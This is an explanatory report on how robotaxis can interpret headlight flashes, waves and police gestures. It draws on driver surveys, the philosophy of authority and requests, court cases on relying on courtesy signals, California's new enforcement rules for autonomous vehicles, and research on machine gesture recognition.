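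Road Safety GB's *To flash or not to flash?* (2011) reports a poll of more than 4,800 motorists in Britain by the motoring charity IAM. Nearly half said they flashed their headlights to warn others of speed checks, nearly 35% to give way and 30% to say thank you. Fewer than 10% never flashed. The Highway Code recommends none of these three uses. Nearly 45% of those polled wanted the Code to include a standard set of meanings. It already gives one, which some of them may not have known.

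Continental Tyres commissioned the most recent survey, of 2,000 Australian drivers, and used it to launch a "dictionary" of road signals, so the company had an interest in finding confusion. *New study shows Aussies don't speak the same road language* (Carsales, 2025) reports that two-thirds of the drivers said a headlight flash warned of police or speed cameras, and 9% said it meant "after you". Others took it to mean "your lights are off" or used it to vent.

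The surveys don't establish that a flash is nearly four times as likely to mean "go ahead" in Britain as in Australia, because they asked different questions. The British poll asked what drivers do, and they could evidently choose several answers. The Australian figures concern what a flash means, apparently without specifying where the driver sees it. A driver can warn of a speed camera on any stretch of road, but "after you" makes sense only when somebody is waiting, so the share of flashes meaning "after you" is probably well above 9% at a junction where the taxi is waiting to turn, even in Australia. None of the three surveys showed drivers a particular junction and asked what they would do after a flash, which is the answer the taxi needs.

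Drivers seem to agree more about polite signals. In the Australian survey, 73% said they would raise a hand to apologise. If a driver hadn't noticed a green light, 71% said they would give one quick beep and only 2% would use a long honk.

The length of a honk may show whether it is friendly or angry. Renge tested this by showing 30 people slides of 20 traffic situations and timing how long they pressed a horn. The honks fell into groups that averaged 40 milliseconds for courtesies and requests, 178 for safety and 288 for annoyance. Renge formed the groups from the honks themselves, so some of the difference comes from the grouping, and lengths varied a great deal within each group. People who had hardly driven tended to honk for longer even when they weren't annoyed. Software that classifies honks from the taxi's microphone might therefore mistake a nervous beginner's honk for an angry one,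 as might a person.

### Signalling differently and giving way differently

Drivers in two places can use the same signals but differ in how often they give way. Dong and colleagues report, without giving rates, that drivers on main roads in China often slow down to let others merge even when they have priority, while North American drivers rarely do. If the difference is real, a driver who slows on a main road in China is more likely to be offering to let someone merge than one who slows in North America, regardless of how either uses their lights.

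A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose two towns have the same signalling habits. In both, half of the drivers about to give way flash first, and so do 10% of those about to drive on. But at a certain kind of junction, 60% of drivers give way in the first town and only 10% do in the second.

| | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers who flash and give way | 30 in 100 | 5 in 100 |
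| Drivers who flash and drive on | 4 in 100 | 9 in 100 |
| Chance that a driver who flashes will give way | 88% | 36% |

A taxi that learned to trust a flash in the first town would be wrong about nearly two in three flashes in the second, even though drivers in both towns use the flash the same way.

The meaning of a vehicle's movement also varies by place. Dong and colleagues summarise a comparison of motorway merging in which British drivers mainly expected a car on the slip road to speed up, while German drivers clearly preferred it to slow down. Renge cites Gregory's account of Egyptian traffic, in which drivers who do not physically block someone pushing in are taken to have let them in. In such traffic, a robotaxi that keeps a generous gap would keep giving way unintentionally.

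Other evidence points to similarity between countries. *How do we study pedestrian interaction with Automated Vehicles?* (Merat, Lee and colleagues, 2019) is an early account of the observations in Leeds, Munich and Athens that Lee and colleagues later analysed in more detail. It reports that people behaved much the same in all three countries. But flashes were so rare that the study couldn't have detected a difference in what drivers in Athens and Leeds meant by them.

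Merat and colleagues also used video and laser scanning to track people's movements. Their preliminary results suggest that drivers gave way to pedestrians mostly when already travelling well below the speed limit, often in congestion. Drivers in one city may therefore seem more courteous than those in another only because their traffic is slower, so comparisons between countries would need to match traffic speeds.

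### Taking a driverless car to a new country

Dong and colleagues recommend tailoring automated driving to each country. They base this recommendation on differences in custom, not on trials of a car before and after such tailoring. The German motoring club ADAC (2025), in a position paper on marker lights for automated cars, explains why the issue will persist while people and machines share the road. Drivers commonly use non-verbal signals to settle who goes first at narrow stretches and busy junctions, but the people inside an automated car are passengers with no direct influence on how it responds.

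A company entering a new country could use its own cars' recordings to measure what signals mean there. For each flash from an oncoming driver, it would note whether that driver then braked or kept going. It should count only cases in which its own car stayed still until the other driver had clearly done one or the other, since a driver may brake simply because the company's car has started to move.

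A company would need about 385 flashes to estimate the share that mean "go ahead" to within five percentage points, if the true share were near half. If drivers flashed each other as often as they did in the Leeds car park, a rate that is very uncertain, collecting 385 flashes would take about 16,000 encounters. A large fleet could manage that in one city, but the result might not hold in the next region, and evidence from Japan suggests that it might even reverse. Until a company has such figures for the place where its cars drive, its claim that they have adapted to local signals gives passengers little idea of what the cars will do when a van flashes its lights.

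## When does a stranger's signal give an agent a reason to act?

Most strangers can affect what an agent should do in only two ways, by giving it information or by waiving a claim of their own. A few, such as police officers, can also give it a reason to act just by telling it to. Even if a company knew what a headlight flash meant in every town, it would still have to decide which kind of influence the flash should have on its cars.

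### Three ways to give someone a reason

In *Giving Practical Reasons*, the philosopher David Enoch (2011) distinguishes three ways people give each other reasons. A reason here is something that counts in favour of an action, whether or not it moves anyone to act. His companion chapter, *Reason-Giving and the Law*, illustrates each way.

Someone about to insult a colleague asks for one reason not to, and a friend points out that the insult would harm the department. The friend has only revealed a reason that already existed. Enoch calls this purely epistemic reason-giving.

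A grocer who raises the price of milk gives customers a reason to buy less of it, because they already had a general reason to save money. Enoch calls this triggering a reason. In another of Enoch's examples, a pedestrian who steps onto the road gives a driver a reason to stop, because drivers already had a reason to stop for anyone who started to cross.

Finally, Enoch imagines asking you to read a mediocre draft on a topic that doesn't much interest you. You had no reason to read it before, but now you do because he asked. He calls this robust reason-giving, and thinks commands probably work the same way.

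These three kinds correspond roughly to treating a signal as evidence, as a concession and as a command. A concession changes the facts by removing an obstacle. The taxi has had a reason to turn since its passenger named a destination, but the van has priority. If the van driver gives way, the taxi no longer has that reason to wait.

| Signal | What it may reveal | What the signaller gives up | What it commands |
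|---|---|---|---|
| Van driver's flash, meaning "go ahead" | The driver has seen the taxi and plans to wait | The van's turn | Nothing; the taxi may decline |
| Pedestrian's raised palm, meaning "stop" | The pedestrian is about to cross, or has seen a danger | Nothing; the pedestrian wants the road | Nothing, unless this person has the power to stop traffic |
| Officer's wave, meaning "go" | The officer has probably stopped the other traffic | Nothing; the officer has no turn to give up | The taxi must go if it safely can |

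Anyone can try to give a reason "robustly", which Enoch defines as intending to give the listener a reason, communicating that intention, and intending both that the listener recognise it and that the reason depend on that recognition. But the attempt creates a reason only if the listener already had some reason to do what this person asks.

Enoch shows the difference with an example from the philosopher David Estlund. A brutal dictator's young son gives you an order, and if you ignore it, his father will punish innocent people. You have a strong reason to do as the boy says, but it comes entirely from the danger to those people. A bystander's warning about the father's temper would have given you the same reason. Similarly, a taxi should make room for a driver who angrily waves it aside and keeps coming, but it should do so to avoid a crash, not because the gesture has any authority.

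So a gesture can't establish its own authority. An officer's wave gives the taxi a reason to go only if it was already true that the taxi should go when an officer waves. The taxi's designers have to decide in advance whose instructions will count.

### One signal can do two jobs

A shopping list and an inventory can contain the same words. If the shopping list doesn't match what is in the bag, the shopper has made a mistake, but if the inventory doesn't match, the inventory is wrong. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, takes this contrast from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe and argues that some signals describe and direct at once. A hen's food call means both "here's food" and "come and eat". The chicks come without first forming a belief about food and then working out what to do.

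A driver's "go ahead" can work in much the same way, and it may contain up to three messages:

- **"I am waiting."** The van driver is the best authority on this, though drivers sometimes change their minds. The taxi can check whether the van is braking.
- **"The road is clear."** The driver may have a better view than the taxi from a high cab, or may not have looked.
- **"Please go."** This is an invitation, so it is neither true nor false, and the taxi can turn it down.

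A human driver who responds to the whole signal at once, as the chicks do, may take a sincere "I am waiting" as a promise that the road is clear. The taxi's software should assess each message separately, because a signal can be good evidence for one and poor evidence for another.

Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, objects that Millikan's wider theory implies that every representation both describes and directs, which would undermine one of the main reasons for treating pushmi-pullyu representations as a special class. That is a serious problem for a theory of representation, but it matters less to the taxi, which can still check a signal's description before following its direction.

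### Drivers can give up only their own turn

*Clarke v Winchurch*, a British Court of Appeal case reported in 1969, shows what can happen when a driver acts on one road user's signal but another road user has not agreed to give way. According to a summary of the case, a bus driver stopped to let a car out of a junction and flashed his lights. The car crept across the front of the bus and had got about a yard past the far side when a moped overtaking the bus hit it. The bus driver had looked in his mirror but hadn't seen the moped.

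The bus driver gave up his place, and the car's driver understood him correctly. But the moped rider had not agreed to wait, and the bus driver could not agree on the rider's behalf. According to a second summary of *Clarke v Winchurch*, most of the judges did not find the car's driver negligent, because he had inched out carefully. He had accepted the bus driver's offer without assuming that everyone else would give way too.

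After the decision, an MP asked the transport minister to change the draft Highway Code to reflect how drivers actually used headlight flashes. Hansard (1968), the official record of Parliament, reports that the minister refused and kept the rule that a flash means the same as a horn. Under that rule, a driver who flashes doesn't officially give up even their own turn.

When the van flashes its lights, it gives up only its own right of way. A cyclist coming up beside the van or a pedestrian crossing the side street still has theirs, so the taxi has to check separately whether each is there and giving way. The flash also allows the taxi to go but doesn't require it to.

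People may also give up a claim unwisely. Schewe, a Canadian road-safety columnist, describes stopping alongside another driver for a man standing in the middle of four lanes. The man stayed where he was and waved them both on. They hesitated, but he kept waving, so they drove on and a stream of traffic followed. A driverless car in this position might do better to wait a little longer, because a pedestrian can still get hurt even when the turn is his to give up.

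### When a command replaces the agent's own judgement

An officer's wave gives the taxi a legal reason to go. Enoch warns that a legal reason is not automatically a genuine one. The rules of chess give a player a chess reason not to move the king into check, but the player may or may not have a real reason to follow those rules. We therefore need to explain why a driver should obey an officer when the driver thinks something else would be better.

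In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz describes the general problem as how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to another person's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), his answer is that a legitimate command is a pre-emptive reason, which combines a reason to do what the authority says with a reason not to act on certain other considerations for or against doing it.

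Suppose the traffic lights have failed and the taxi calculates that its queue is the longest and should go next, but the officer directing traffic raises a palm. On Raz's account, the length of the queue no longer counts, because the officer's job is to decide which queue moves. If the signal were an ordinary reason, the taxi would weigh it against the length of the queue and might go.

A command replaces only the reasons within the authority's scope. The Encyclopedia gives the example of a workplace manager, whose instruction may override an employee's view that another task would be more efficient, but not the objection that the assigned task is dangerous or immoral. An officer's wave therefore settles whose turn it is, but the taxi must still stop for a child who runs into the road.

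Under Raz's test, someone has authority over people if they would do better at what they already have reason to do by accepting that person's directives as binding than by relying on their own judgement. This could favour the officer. Suppose, as an invented example, that the officer gets a decision wrong once in 1,000 times and the taxi, stuck behind a lorry, once in 50. If their errors are independent and the taxi overrules the officer whenever they disagree, about 95% of those overrides will be mistakes. The officer also makes the junction easier for everyone to predict, and Raz thinks the ability to coordinate people is a major, perhaps the main, source of political authority.

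Critics of Raz say it can't be rational to ignore the facts of a particular case. Raz replies that people should watch for clear cases in which a directive has gone wrong, and not reconsider it every time. For the taxi, a child in its path is a clear case, but a slightly more efficient order of queues isn't.

### Which bystanders have that standing?

The van driver fails Raz's test. The driver sees only part of the junction and may be in a hurry, and the taxi loses little by treating the flash as evidence and checking it. Most other drivers and pedestrians fail the test for the same reasons.

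A harder case is a passer-by who stands before a blind bend after a crash and holds up a palm to stop traffic. She can see a wreck that the taxi's sensors can't detect, so for a few minutes the taxi would do better to follow her signals. Raz's test therefore seems to give her some authority. The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that a client who would do better by following a financial adviser's instructions still doesn't have to answer to the adviser for ignoring them. Nathan Adams adds the requirement that an authority be trustworthy and recognise the responsibility that comes with giving directives. The passer-by might meet that requirement, but the taxi would have trouble finding out whether she does.

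The taxi should stop for her on either view, since her raised palm is good evidence of danger. The views differ in practice only once the taxi can see whether the road is safe. If the road is plainly clear and she is still holding up her palm, a taxi that treats the signal as evidence may go on slowly, though it would have to stay if she were a police officer.

Millikan's discussion of official acts helps explain the difference. Only the chair can adjourn a meeting by saying it is adjourned. A householder who puts up a sign saying "This road is legally closed" has made a false statement, even if they believe they have the right to close the road. The sign could still be useful evidence of a hole ahead.

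Having the right status doesn't guarantee the result, however. If the chair adjourns the meeting and the members go on to debate three more motions, the meeting has still been adjourned, but anyone who expected the debate to stop was wrong. Likewise, an officer's wave entitles the taxi to go even if a driver on the cross street ignores the officer's signal to stop, but the taxi still has to check for such drivers.

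### Putting a stranger's request through a robot's rules

*Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) turns similar questions into a procedure for a robot, with five conditions for accepting a directive: the robot knows how to do it, is physically able to, can do it now given its other goals, has a social role that obliges it to, and would not violate any norm by doing it.

Their rule for the last two conditions is:

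obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

A robot adopts a goal if it is obliged to achieve it and is not permitted to refrain. The obligation depends on who is speaking. A supervisor can set ordinary goals, but only an administrator can set goals from a reserved list. The robot may refuse anything that could harm a person or itself.

Now suppose the taxi stops to let its passenger out and boxes in a parked car. The car's driver asks the taxi to back up two metres.

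| Condition | Does the taxi meet it? |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Yes, it knows how to reverse |
| Capacity | Yes, its rear sensors work and there is room |
| Goal priority and timing | Not until the passenger has got out |
| Social role and obligation | No, the driver is neither its supervisor nor its administrator |
| Normative permissibility | Yes, once a cyclist behind has passed |

Under these rules the taxi would refuse because the driver has the wrong role. She shouldn't be able to give it orders, but it should still move. Its company presumably doesn't want its cars to trap people, and the taxi can learn from her request that it is trapping someone. That gives it a reason to move under a goal it already has. Only people with the right role should be able to set the taxi's goals, but anyone should be able to give it information that affects how it pursues them.

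A demonstration by Briggs and Scheutz shows why the taxi also needs to check that information. A small humanoid robot refused an order to walk forward because its sensors found no support ahead. When the operator said, "I will catch you," the robot agreed to walk. The assurance created an exception to the safety rule, and Briggs and Scheutz describe no check on whether the operator could catch the robot. Accepting an unchecked assurance may be acceptable when it comes from a trusted operator, but if the taxi accepted "it's clear behind you" from any stranger, it might reverse into the cyclist.

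### Is it disrespectful to treat people's words as evidence?

People who ask for help usually want others to respond to them, and may reasonably dislike being treated as a source of data. Enoch contrasts two people who read his draft. One reads it because he asked. The other doesn't care about his request and reads it only to please the head of department, who overheard it. Both do what he wanted, but his request fully succeeds only with the first.

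Mossé argues in *How Requests Create Reasons* that a stranger's request can give us a reason to act, even if the stranger has no authority over us. We have a general duty to help people but a lot of freedom over whom we help and when. If we see a lost stranger in the subway, we can tell ourselves that we'll help the next one. Once the stranger asks for help, we need a reason to refuse in this particular case. Mossé would therefore think that a taxi that treated a request only as information had missed the reason created by the request itself.

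*What Makes Requests Normative?* (2022) defends the opposing view that a request gives us a reason to act by revealing what somebody wants. If you learned in some other way that I wanted the salt, you would have the same reason to pass it. This explains why "you are standing on my foot" works as a request even though it is literally a report. Similarly, if a wheelchair user tells the taxi that it is blocking a ramp, the taxi should move because she needs the ramp, and it can do so without taking orders from her.

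So an agent that treats strangers' words as evidence can still help them if it gives their interests some weight. It may even be fairer than one that responds mainly to requests, since Mossé acknowledges that people who ask often can end up with more than their share of help. A taxi that attends to need should also wait for a timid pedestrian who never signals.

Mossé's argument is still a useful warning for a company with a large fleet. If every car can leave a stranger's problem to the next car, the fleet may never help anyone. Mossé allows that a justified policy can settle such questions in advance. For instance, someone who researches charities and donates online may have no new reason to give when they meet a collector outside a shop. A company could likewise decide that its cars will call for help in an emergency and give people extra time to cross, but won't run errands. The cars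 would then need a decent way to refuse, and Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) argue that the wording of a robot's refusal matters.

The objection is strongest when a stranger is refusing permission. Suppose a householder tells the taxi not to turn round in her driveway. She has no authority over its route, but the driveway is hers and the taxi needed her permission even before she spoke, so it should turn somewhere else. If it treated her "no" only as evidence that she would be annoyed, it might decide that its passenger's hurry mattered more and use the driveway anyway.

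## Whose signals must be obeyed, and who is responsible when a wave leads to a crash?

Drivers are legally required to obey a few people, such as police officers directing traffic, even when their signals contradict the traffic lights. A wave or flash of headlights from anyone else doesn't change who has right of way. A driver who relies on such a signal and crashes often bears half the blame or more, although courts may excuse someone who moved slowly and kept looking. The same rules apply to driverless cars, and California now also lets officials contact the company behind a car directly.

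### Who can bind a driver

Many countries base their road rules on the United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), better known as the Vienna Convention. Article 6 requires road users to obey promptly any instruction from an authorised official who is directing traffic. These officials must be easy to identify from a distance, both day and night.

The Convention also ranks signals that conflict. Traffic lights outrank priority signs, and an official's instructions outrank lights, signs, road markings and the ordinary traffic rules. The taxi must go if an officer waves it through a red light and wait if she holds up a palm while the light is green. Ambulance drivers must obey her too, because countries may excuse emergency vehicles from almost all of the Convention's rules of the road, but not from the duty to follow an official's instructions.

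Article 6 lists three standard stop signals, but only as a recommendation to national lawmakers. An arm raised upright stops everyone except drivers who can no longer stop safely or are already in the junction. Arms stretched out sideways stop traffic that would cut across the line of the arms. A swinging red light stops whoever it is pointed at. An officer who has stretched out her arms may then lower them, apparently without cancelling the order. A taxi that reaches the junction a few seconds later may therefore have to wait even though the officer's arms are at her sides.

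The Convention allows drivers to flash their headlights as a substitute for the horn, but not to mean "go ahead". Drivers may sound the horn to avoid an accident or, outside towns, to warn someone they are about to overtake. At night they may flash instead, and by day they may flash only to announce that they are overtaking.

The United States is not a party to the Convention, so the duty to obey an officer there comes mainly from state law. California's Vehicle Code makes it unlawful to wilfully disobey a lawful signal from a uniformed peace officer. Section 21462 requires drivers to follow traffic lights unless a police or traffic officer directs otherwise, the same ranking as in the Convention. Flaggers have a narrower power under section 21367, which makes it unlawful to disobey someone directing traffic for the highway authority through or around road works. A flagger who directed cars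 at the next junction instead would have no more authority there than any other bystander.

British drivers must obey police and school crossing patrols too, but ministers have long refused to make other drivers' flashes binding. In 1965 the transport minister said that a flash should not be taken as conceding or claiming priority (Hansard, 1965). Two years later an MP asked how many accidents had resulted from misunderstood flashes, and the government had no figures. The junior minister explained that officials had considered a full code of headlight signals in 1962 and found it impracticable (Hansard, 1967).

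Rules 110 and 111 of the Highway Code still follow that policy, and under the Road Traffic Act 1988 a court may consider a breach of the Code when deciding who was at fault.

### "I will wait" or "it is clear"?

When a driver acts on a signal and hits someone else, the court has to decide whether the signaller promised only to wait or also promised that the road was clear.

In *Clarke v Winchurch*, a bus driver flashed, a car crept out in front of the bus, and a moped overtaking the bus hit the car. The Court of Appeal chose the narrower meaning of the flash. The High Court of Barbados, in *Desmond Nicholls v ACE Engineering et al* (2014), quotes its conclusion that the flash meant merely "Come on so far as I am concerned".

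Road Traffic Accident Law's *Clarke v Winchurch (1969)* reports that the moped rider was wholly to blame, though the dissenting judge would have put 20% of the blame on the car's driver, even though he had been careful. Lord Justice Phillimore reasoned that someone who passes stationary traffic on a small vehicle can see little of what is happening on the other side, so they must ride in a way that lets them deal with an emergency at once.

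A less careful driver lost a similar argument in the Court of Appeal in *Fagan v Jeffers* (2005). George Jeffers was turning right off a London road. Two vans had stopped side by side in the oncoming lanes, short of a "KEEP CLEAR" marking, and he drove through the gap they had left. Patrick Fagan was riding a scooter along the inside of the vans, and neither saw the other in time to avoid a collision. The trial judge divided the blame equally, so Fagan received half of the £37,500 the parties had agreed his injuries were worth.

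The Court of Appeal upheld that division. Mr Justice Wilson held that a driver crossing in front of stopped traffic must not complete the turn until satisfied that nothing is coming up the inside, which often involves "a mixture of crawling and peering". Jeffers had written that the scooter entered "my space". The judge thought this suggested that Jeffers had treated the gap like a green filter light, when the scooter had as much right to be there.

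Nobody had flashed their headlights at Jeffers. The vans had stopped because of the "KEEP CLEAR" marking on the road, and the trial judge thought this mattered for Fagan too. A bus that stops for no obvious reason warns a rider that something may be crossing in front of it, but vans stopped at such a marking give a weaker warning. The taxi could make Jeffers's mistake if its software treated every stopped vehicle as an offer to give way.

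In *Smith v Fowler*, a case at Aberdeen Sheriff Court, a van in the outer of two oncoming lanes stopped and flashed its lights to let Ms Fowler turn right, according to the law firm Thompsons Scotland. She turned and struck Mr Smith's car, which was coming along the inner lane. The sheriff found that, despite the flash, she had caused the crash by failing to check that lane, and cited the Highway Code's advice against relying on other drivers' signals.

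American courts have considered the same two meanings in disputes over "courtesy waves". In *Sweet v. Ringwelski* (1961), a lorry driver in Michigan stopped and waved a ten-year-old girl across the road, and a car in the next lane hit her. The state's Supreme Court held that a jury could find the lorry driver negligent. A child may reasonably assume that an adult who waves her across has checked for other traffic. This reasoning applies less well to an adult driver, who can check for herself, and even less well to a robotaxi equipped with sensors.

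The bus driver in *Clarke* and the van driver in Aberdeen both waited as they had offered to. In the Barbados case, the driver who flashed his lights was himself involved in the collision. Richelle Nurse had stopped to turn right into a factory yard when Desmond Nicholls, coming the other way, flashed his lights. She turned and they collided. Nicholls said he had switched the lights on by mistake, and that in any case a flash doesn't mean it is safe to cross. Nurse replied that he had done nothing to correct the mistake.

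Nicholls asked for judgment without a trial, and the court refused. The judge thought flashing to let people through was so common on the island's roads that the limits of a driver's duty were open to argument. She did not decide who was to blame, but her reasoning leaves room for a local custom to make the person who uses it partly responsible, even if the traffic rules give the signal no force.

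English courts have divided the blame when a signal with an official meaning was wrong. Road Traffic Accident Law's *Wadsworth v Gillespie* describes a motorcyclist who approached a T-junction with the left indicator on but rode straight ahead. A driver waiting there trusted the indicator and pulled out. The court found the motorcyclist one-third at fault for the misleading signal and the driver two-thirds at fault for relying on it.

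The state may also penalise a driver, whatever happens to the claim for damages. DailyDriven's *Gentleman's agreement driving brought to court* (2025) describes a Romanian driver who lost his licence for failing to give way. He argued that an oncoming driver had flashed to let him through, but they met in the middle of the junction. The judge rejected the defence because Romanian traffic regulations give a flash no fixed meaning.

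These rulings suggest that the taxi waiting to turn across the van's path should accept the offer cautiously. If it turns because of the flash alone and hits a cyclist coming up beside the van, its company should expect to take much of the blame. The company would have a better defence if the taxi waited for the van to stop, edged out and paused where its sensors could see past the van. The cyclist would also be more likely to avoid a crash.

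### How "flash for cash" uses the priority rules

The "flash for cash" fraud depends on others blaming the driver who accepted the flash and pulled out, and the cases suggest that they often will. Victims who cannot prove the flash happened have very little defence, and even proof may not be enough to clear them of blame.

Fraudsters in Romania used the same rule as a threat. DailyDriven describes groups that drove already damaged cars in chosen areas. After the collision, they either claimed compensation or threatened to call the police unless the victim paid for repairs on the spot. A victim who knew the law had reason to pay, since a court was unlikely to accept the flash as an excuse.

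The Insurance Fraud Bureau, a body funded by British insurers, estimated in the early 2010s that "crash for cash" fraud cost £392 million a year. That figure covers every kind of staged or invented collision, including those in which a fraudster brakes hard in front of the victim, so it doesn't show how common the headlight version was.

A robotaxi would be an awkward target for this kind of fraud because it keeps records. The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's rules for commercial driverless services, requires each car to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the data must be kept for three years. The recording may well show both the flash and a van that never slowed. It would not show the van driver's intent, and he could say, as Nicholls did, that he had touched the switch by mistake. Several similar incidents involving the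 same driver would be more convincing evidence of fraud.

### What the law asks of driverless cars

In California, a company that wants to carry the public in driverless cars must certify that its system is designed to comply with the same Vehicle Code that applies to human drivers, except when safety requires departing from it. That code includes the duty to obey officers and flaggers, so the company has to design its cars to respond to them.

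The state has given officials other ways to deal with a car that has no driver, through a 2024 law, AB 1777, and regulations from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits these companies need. The DMV announced the regulations in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The table draws on the statute, as reproduced by FindLaw and in Public.law's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, and on a briefing for legislators, the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

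| Measure | What an official can do | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of noncompliance | Report a traffic violation that a peace officer has seen a car commit | Send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as a clear danger |
| Emergency telephone line | Call whenever the company has a car on a public road | Answer within 30 seconds, with someone who can stop the car, move it as directed or let the official move it |
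| Two-way voice link | Speak to that person from beside the car | Connect the official within 30 seconds |
| Manual override, where fitted | Immobilise or move the car in an emergency | Give police and firefighters access and training |
| Emergency geofencing message | Name an area that cars must leave or avoid | Send that direction to the fleet within two minutes |

The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) gives the same starting date for notices of noncompliance. Heavy goods vehicles are exempt from the statute's voice-link and override requirements.

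A notice is weaker than a traffic ticket. It carries no set penalty and creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company may contest it. Still, it is easier to issue than the substitute for a ticket that police in Austin, Texas, devised. According to the Police Executive Research Forum's report *The Future of Autonomous Vehicles and Policing* (2025), an officer there had to write a criminal complaint and get a colleague to swear to it. A lieutenant then checked who owned the car before sending the complaint to court. Austin police had issued three of these complaints.

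California's DMV can put serious pressure on a company through its permit. It could once only suspend or revoke a permit, but it can now also limit a fleet's size, hours or area. In November 2026 it barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways, Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

The two-minute geofencing deadline is for sending the instruction to the fleet, not for getting the last car out. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that commenters objected to a draft that went further than the statute, which requires the company to issue a direction to its fleet. The DMV then changed its definition to match the statute. It still says that cars inside the area must leave and others must not enter, and that a company may lose part or all of its permit for a breach.

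Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel "safely and legally" without a person controlling or monitoring it. A car that ignored a police officer's signal would be unlikely to meet that test. The Act also makes a company answerable for how an authorised vehicle drives. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

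The original Vienna Convention required every moving vehicle to have a driver. An amendment, Article 34 bis, treats that requirement as met when an automated system complies with the relevant technical rules and national law. The United Nations records that the amendment was accepted in January 2022. Article 34 bis adds no rule about police officers, so the duty to obey them still comes from Article 6. The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles likewise rely on national traffic law, which the vehicle must follow wherever it operates.

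### What a telephone line leaves to gestures

Police could call a robotaxi company before California required it. The Culver City Police Department's *Waymo autonomously driven Jaguar I-Pace* (2024), a bulletin for officers, told them to call Waymo or press a button on the steering wheel, then identify themselves and ask for manual mode. They could then drive the car out of the road. The new law adds a deadline. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, one call to Waymo about its stranded cars was on hold for 53 minutes.

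On a call, the company's employee can ask questions that a gesture leaves open, such as who the officer is, which car she means and where it should go. An impostor could also call, so the company still has to decide how to verify callers. Geofencing gives the company more time to plan its checks, because an agency must notify it before starting to send messages, and the two can agree in advance how to recognise a genuine message.

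But a call is far too slow for directing moving traffic. At 50 km/h a car covers more than 400 metres in 30 seconds and about 1.7 kilometres in two minutes. An officer who needs the taxi to stop at her junction has a few seconds and may have a dozen other vehicles to direct, so she will raise her hand.

Geofencing works best when police know early which streets will close. Austin's dispatch system automatically emails the companies about serious fires, but the city found that police calls changed too quickly for automatic emails. San Francisco's deputy police chief, Nicole Jones, told PERF that one shooting may close a whole block while another does not. San Francisco therefore asks dispatchers to request a geofence whenever they reroute buses, because a reroute is a fairly good sign that a street is closed.

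The statute also defines an emergency as a sudden, unexpected occurrence. Funeral processions and special events usually don't fit that definition, but they are among the occasions when police most often see driverless cars ignore officers' directions. A city can still ask a company to keep its cars away from a parade, but in Phoenix this has required a time-consuming phone call for each closure around the sports arenas.

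Jones warned that her officers would not remember 50 sets of instructions if 50 companies arrived, and a Los Angeles commander wanted a single call centre for the whole industry. An officer can use a raised palm without knowing who made the car, but the signal works only if the car recognises it. Jones said that the cars in San Francisco had "tremendous trouble dealing with human traffic control".

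Under the law, flaggers and school crossing guards depend more on gestures than police do. AB 1777's definition of an emergency response official names dispatchers, peace officers and first responders. The list is open-ended, but a flagger doesn't seem to fit it, and routine road works are hardly an emergency. For driverless lorries, the DMV's rules require remote staff to follow traffic control personnel when a detour takes the vehicle off its approved route. A robotaxi that meets a flagger with a stop sign must obey like any other car, but it may have to rely only on the flagger's sign, clothing and arm movements.

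## Can machines recognise the signal and the person giving it?

Software trained on recordings of police officers can recognise a small set of official gestures fairly well. General-purpose AI models have done much worse with everyday gestures, although newer models have since overtaken the ones researchers tested. There is far less research on how a machine could work out who a gesture is meant for, or tell a police officer from someone dressed like one.

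### Six steps from an arm to a decision

Suppose the taxi reaches a junction where an officer is directing traffic. Its software has to complete six steps to respond correctly, and it can fail at any of them.

| Step | Example of an error |
|---|---|
| Detect the person | The software misses an officer standing in front of a parked police van |
| Track the person's pose over time | A bus passes in front of the officer, and the taxi acts on a command that has since changed |
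| Classify the gesture | The officer lowers her arm after a "stop", and the software takes the movement for a "go" |
| Decide whom the gesture addresses | The taxi stops for a palm meant for the next lane |
| Judge the signaller's standing | The taxi obeys a cyclist in a yellow jacket who is waving to a friend |
| Combine the gesture with lights and signs | The software reads the officer's "go" correctly, but the taxi waits because the light is red |

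Losing sight of an officer is a practical problem for self-driving cars. One of Waymo's recalls in November 2026 came after a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions before something blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

Small error rates add up over six steps. If the software got each step right 98% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all six right in about 89% of encounters. Real errors aren't independent, since poor light can spoil several steps at once. Some errors are also harmless, since a taxi that misreads a "stop" signal may stop anyway because the car in front has stopped.

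Research on traffic gestures concentrates on tracking and classifying them. Many systems reduce the person to a skeleton, a set of points marking joints such as the shoulders, elbows and wrists, and classify how those points move. This makes the systems less sensitive to clothing and background, but it also discards the uniform, so another part of the software has to judge who the person is.

### Official police gestures

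Chinese traffic police use a standard set of gestures, which is convenient for testing machine recognition. *RSC-GestureNet* (Li, Gao and Fu, 2026) describes a system trained to recognise eight of these commands, plus a "no gesture" class. The system classifies about two seconds of video at a time and uses only past frames, as a moving car would have to.

The system was right 93.3% of the time on recordings it had not trained on. This figure overstates its performance, because a program that always answered "no gesture" would have been right 57% of the time. The F1 score is a fairer measure, combining missed and false detections into one number between 0 and 1. Averaged over the nine classes, so that rare commands count as much as common ones, the system's F1 score was 0.92, compared with 0.08 for always answering "no gesture".

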